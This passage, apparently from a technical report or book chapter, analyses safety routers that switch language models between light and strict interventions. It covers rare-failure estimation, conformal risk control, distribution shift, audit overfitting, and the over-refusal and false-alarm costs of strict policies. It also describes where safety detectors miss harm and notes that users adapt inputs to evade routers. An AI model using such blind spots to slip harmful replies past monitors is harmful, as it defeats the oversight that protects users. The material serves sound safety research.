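The switching rule also requires accurate estimates of very small probabilities. If a builder tests n independent inputs and sees no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show that a group of inputs is below the threshold r/(r + C), the builder therefore needs about 3C/r tests without a failure. With r = 1, that is about 300 tests for C = 100 and 30,000 for C = 10,000. A classifier's estimate of 0.01% needs just as much checking before anyone relies on it.

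In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a single reply can miss. They gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests and compared one reply per request, generated by always picking the most likely next word, with 10,000 replies per request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one, 10,000 replies each |
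|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column may be too high, since a judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply on 63% of requests through its errors alone. But the differences between models suggest that much of the increase is real. Rare failures also matter at scale, since a model that gives a harmful reply once in a million queries will average one a day if it receives a million queries a day.

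To avoid generating so many replies, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They steer a copy of the model so that it produces harmful replies more often, then give each of its replies a weight:

estimated probability = average of [h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)]

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge calls reply x harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write that reply, and q(x) is the probability that the steered copy would. A harmful reply that the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to write counts as a thousandth of a reply. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

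This makes rare failures much more practical to measure, but it requires access to the model's internals, and the same judge also assessed the ordinary replies used for comparison. The method also measures the risk of only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a builder should test several wordings of each request.

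The best estimation method also depends on how much each kind of error counts. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their stand-in for a harmful output was a particular word fragment that a very small model almost never produces. Their own method generally did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted far more. Some other methods often found no failures and returned exactly zero. A router that accepted that estimate would choose the light intervention no matter how large C was.

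### When the inputs change

A router can become the wrong choice when its traffic changes, even if its error rates were measured well. Suppose the share of harmful requests in the example rises from 1% to 5% while the detector works as before. The detector now misses 25 harmful requests, and constant strictness becomes the better policy once C exceeds 361, instead of 1,881. With C = 500, the router's cost rises from 2,995 to 12,975, while always being strict costs 9,500. The operator would see only a rise in the share of inputs flagged, from 5.9% to 9.5%.

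The detector can also get worse on kinds of requests that were missing from its training data. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) predicted from the text of a request which of 44 language models would reply harmfully. They used published results on 393 harmful requests in seven categories and measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The predictor scored 0.856 on a random split, but 0.651 when whole categories were left out of the training data.

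On random splits, the router caused 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points less harm than the best single model, even when that model was chosen in hindsight. When categories were held out, the tuned router almost always sent every request to the same model. It caused 0.7 to 3.1 points less harm on average than the single model that had done best in training, but the median difference was zero.

Comparing the router with a single model picked in hindsight would have made the router look worse than it was. With categories held out, picking in hindsight lowered the single model's harm rate by 4.5 to 11.3 points, depending on the number of models in the pool. These figures aren't very stable. The 11.3-point drop, at the largest pool size, came from counting a reply as harmful if either of two judges flagged it, and using one judge alone gave a drop of 1.2 points. Copyright requests also had a large influence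 on the figures. The results still support testing on held-out families before relying on a router's miss rate.

Some users will adapt their inputs to the router, so its miss rate may be higher in use than on a fixed test set.

### Limiting risk instead of pricing it

An operator who can't settle on a value for C can instead set a limit on harm and choose the most helpful router that stays within it. The limit still implies a judgment about how bad a harmful reply is compared with a needless restriction. Moving the example's detector from its original setting to the more sensitive one prevents 4 harmful replies and adds 2,475 false alarms, or about 619 for each harmful reply prevented. An operator who keeps the original setting because 5 misses are within the limit is treating a harmful reply as less bad than about 619 needless restrictions.

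Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, use a limit to decide between a helpful model and a more cautious guardian, which can be another model or a person. Their method works as follows:

1. The helpful model scores each candidate reply from 0 to 1.
2. The system keeps every candidate whose score is within λ of the highest.
3. If only one candidate remains, the system uses it. If several remain, the guardian picks the safest of them.

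A larger λ hands more decisions to the guardian. To set it, the builder measures the average loss R(λ) on n calibration examples, with each loss between 0 and 1, and takes the smallest λ for which

(n × R(λ) + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The expected loss on a new input is then at most α, however good or bad the models' scores are. This technique is called conformal risk control. It requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information.

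Overman and Bayati tested this on 3,552 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset of risky requests, keeping only pairs in which the more helpful reply was less safe. They measured how often the system picked the more helpful reply and how much more harmful its choice was than the safer reply, on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

| Policy | Picked the more helpful reply | Average excess severity | Decisions passed to the guardian |
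|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful model alone | 51.9% | 0.676 | 0% |
| Limit of 0.40 | 39.3% | 0.379 | 52% |
| Limit of 0.30 | 32.5% | 0.245 | 72% |
| Limit of 0.10 | 21.4% | 0.080 | 92% |
| Guardian alone | 15.6% | 0 | 100% |

Average severity stayed within every limit, and the method picked the helpful reply 1 to 4 points more often than comparable random switching did. This gain is small, and the guardian was a rule that used the human severity labels, which no deployed system has. The guarantee also applies only on average. With a limit of 0.40, results had a mean of 0.379 and a standard deviation of 0.064, so some of the 30 trials probably exceeded the limit.

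For rare harms, the formula also requires many calibration examples. Even if none of them shows any loss, the formula's left side is 1/(n + 1), so with 500 examples, no setting can satisfy a limit below about 0.2%. A limit of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 examples.

*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) trains a gate that decides when a simple, interpretable model can replace a complex one. It limits the violation rate among the inputs sent to the simple model, with a chosen level of confidence. A limit over all inputs would be less informative, because a router could meet it by sending nearly everything to the complex model while failing often on the few inputs it sends to the simple one. On 35 datasets, the gate sent more inputs to the simple model than regression-based alternatives did, while keeping violations under control.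 The paper leaves robustness to changing inputs for future work. *RACER* (2026) adds risk control to existing routers by having them return a set of models instead of one.

A router can also adjust its caution as it runs. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) requires replies to satisfy users with at least a set probability. The router becomes more cautious as its running tally of violations grows, and it adds a safety margin for uncertainty. With both the tally and the margin, it met the requirement in almost all trials. Without either one, it cost less but almost never met the requirement. Such a tally works only if the operator learns about violations, and someone who wanted a harmful reply is unlikely to report receiving one.

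### Routers that pass an audit and then fail

Choosing the cheapest router that meets a limit on one sample is risky, because it may have met the limit by luck. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens for routers that choose between language models or decline to answer. Each router had to keep its average loss on answered questions below a ceiling and answer a minimum share of questions. For 19 types of task, the researchers built the routers on one part of the data, audited them on a second and tested the approved ones on a third.

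| Rule for approving a router | Cases with an approved router | Approved routers that broke a limit on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that passes the audit | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Must pass by 5 points | 87.7% | 7.3% |
| Must pass by 10 points | 86.3% | 1.8% |
| Must pass by 15 points | 82.7% | 0.4% |
| Resampling plus a 5-point margin | 85.8% | 0.7% |
| Formal test that corrects for the number of routers | 78.4% | 0.1% |

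When a router was chosen on one sample and only that router was audited on another, 21.1% of approved routers still failed. Hu and colleagues propose a resampling rule that estimates how much each router's audit results could vary by chance. The rule usually replaced the cheapest router with a more expensive one instead of rejecting them all. A simple margin did nearly as well, so an operator can avoid most of these failures without an elaborate method.

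However, the ceilings in this study allowed average losses of 30% to 70%, and the losses measured answer quality, not harm. A 5-point margin is meaningless when the limit is one harmful reply in 1,000. An operator needs an exact statistical test and far more audit data for a limit that low.

### What routing saves and what it adds

The main argument for routing is that treating every input strictly restricts many inputs needlessly. In the example, constant strictness does this to 9,900 inputs, while the router does it to 495. Bhatti and Vaddina found that the least harmful of their 44 models refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. *PatchBench* (2026) reports a similar trade-off within one model, where applying a refusal vector to every input can produce high refusal rates on harmful prompts but makes responses to harmless ones noticeably worse.

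This explains why so many steering methods are now designed to be selective. *ALTSTEER* reviews several, including SafeSwitch, which steers only when a probe of the model's internal state indicates danger, and AdaSteer, which varies the steering strength. *GAPS* (2026) narrows the intervention further by steering a neuron, at each step of a reply, only if its current activation fits the unwanted behaviour better than the wanted one.

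However, a router is one more part that can fail, as operators of deployed safety routers have found. If the example's detector is down for 1% of traffic and the system defaults to the light intervention, the expected number of harmful replies rises from 5 to about 6. The detector may also need retesting whenever the operator changes the model, the system prompt or any of the interventions, whereas a strict intervention that is always on needs no detector.

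Routing can also treat two users differently when they ask nearly the same question, because one phrasing scored just above the threshold. Often the difference in wording doesn't affect the risk, and the user usually can't find out what triggered the switch.

False alarms can also affect one group much more than others. Suppose nurses send 500 of the 9,900 harmless inputs, and the detector flags 200 of them because nurses ask about overdoses as part of their work. Their false-alarm rate is 40%, while everyone else's is about 3%. The total is still 495, so the router's cost in the table doesn't change. An operator can prevent this by setting a maximum false-alarm rate for each group as well as a limit on harm. Meeting both limits may require a better detector, or a strict intervention that still gives nurses most of what they need.
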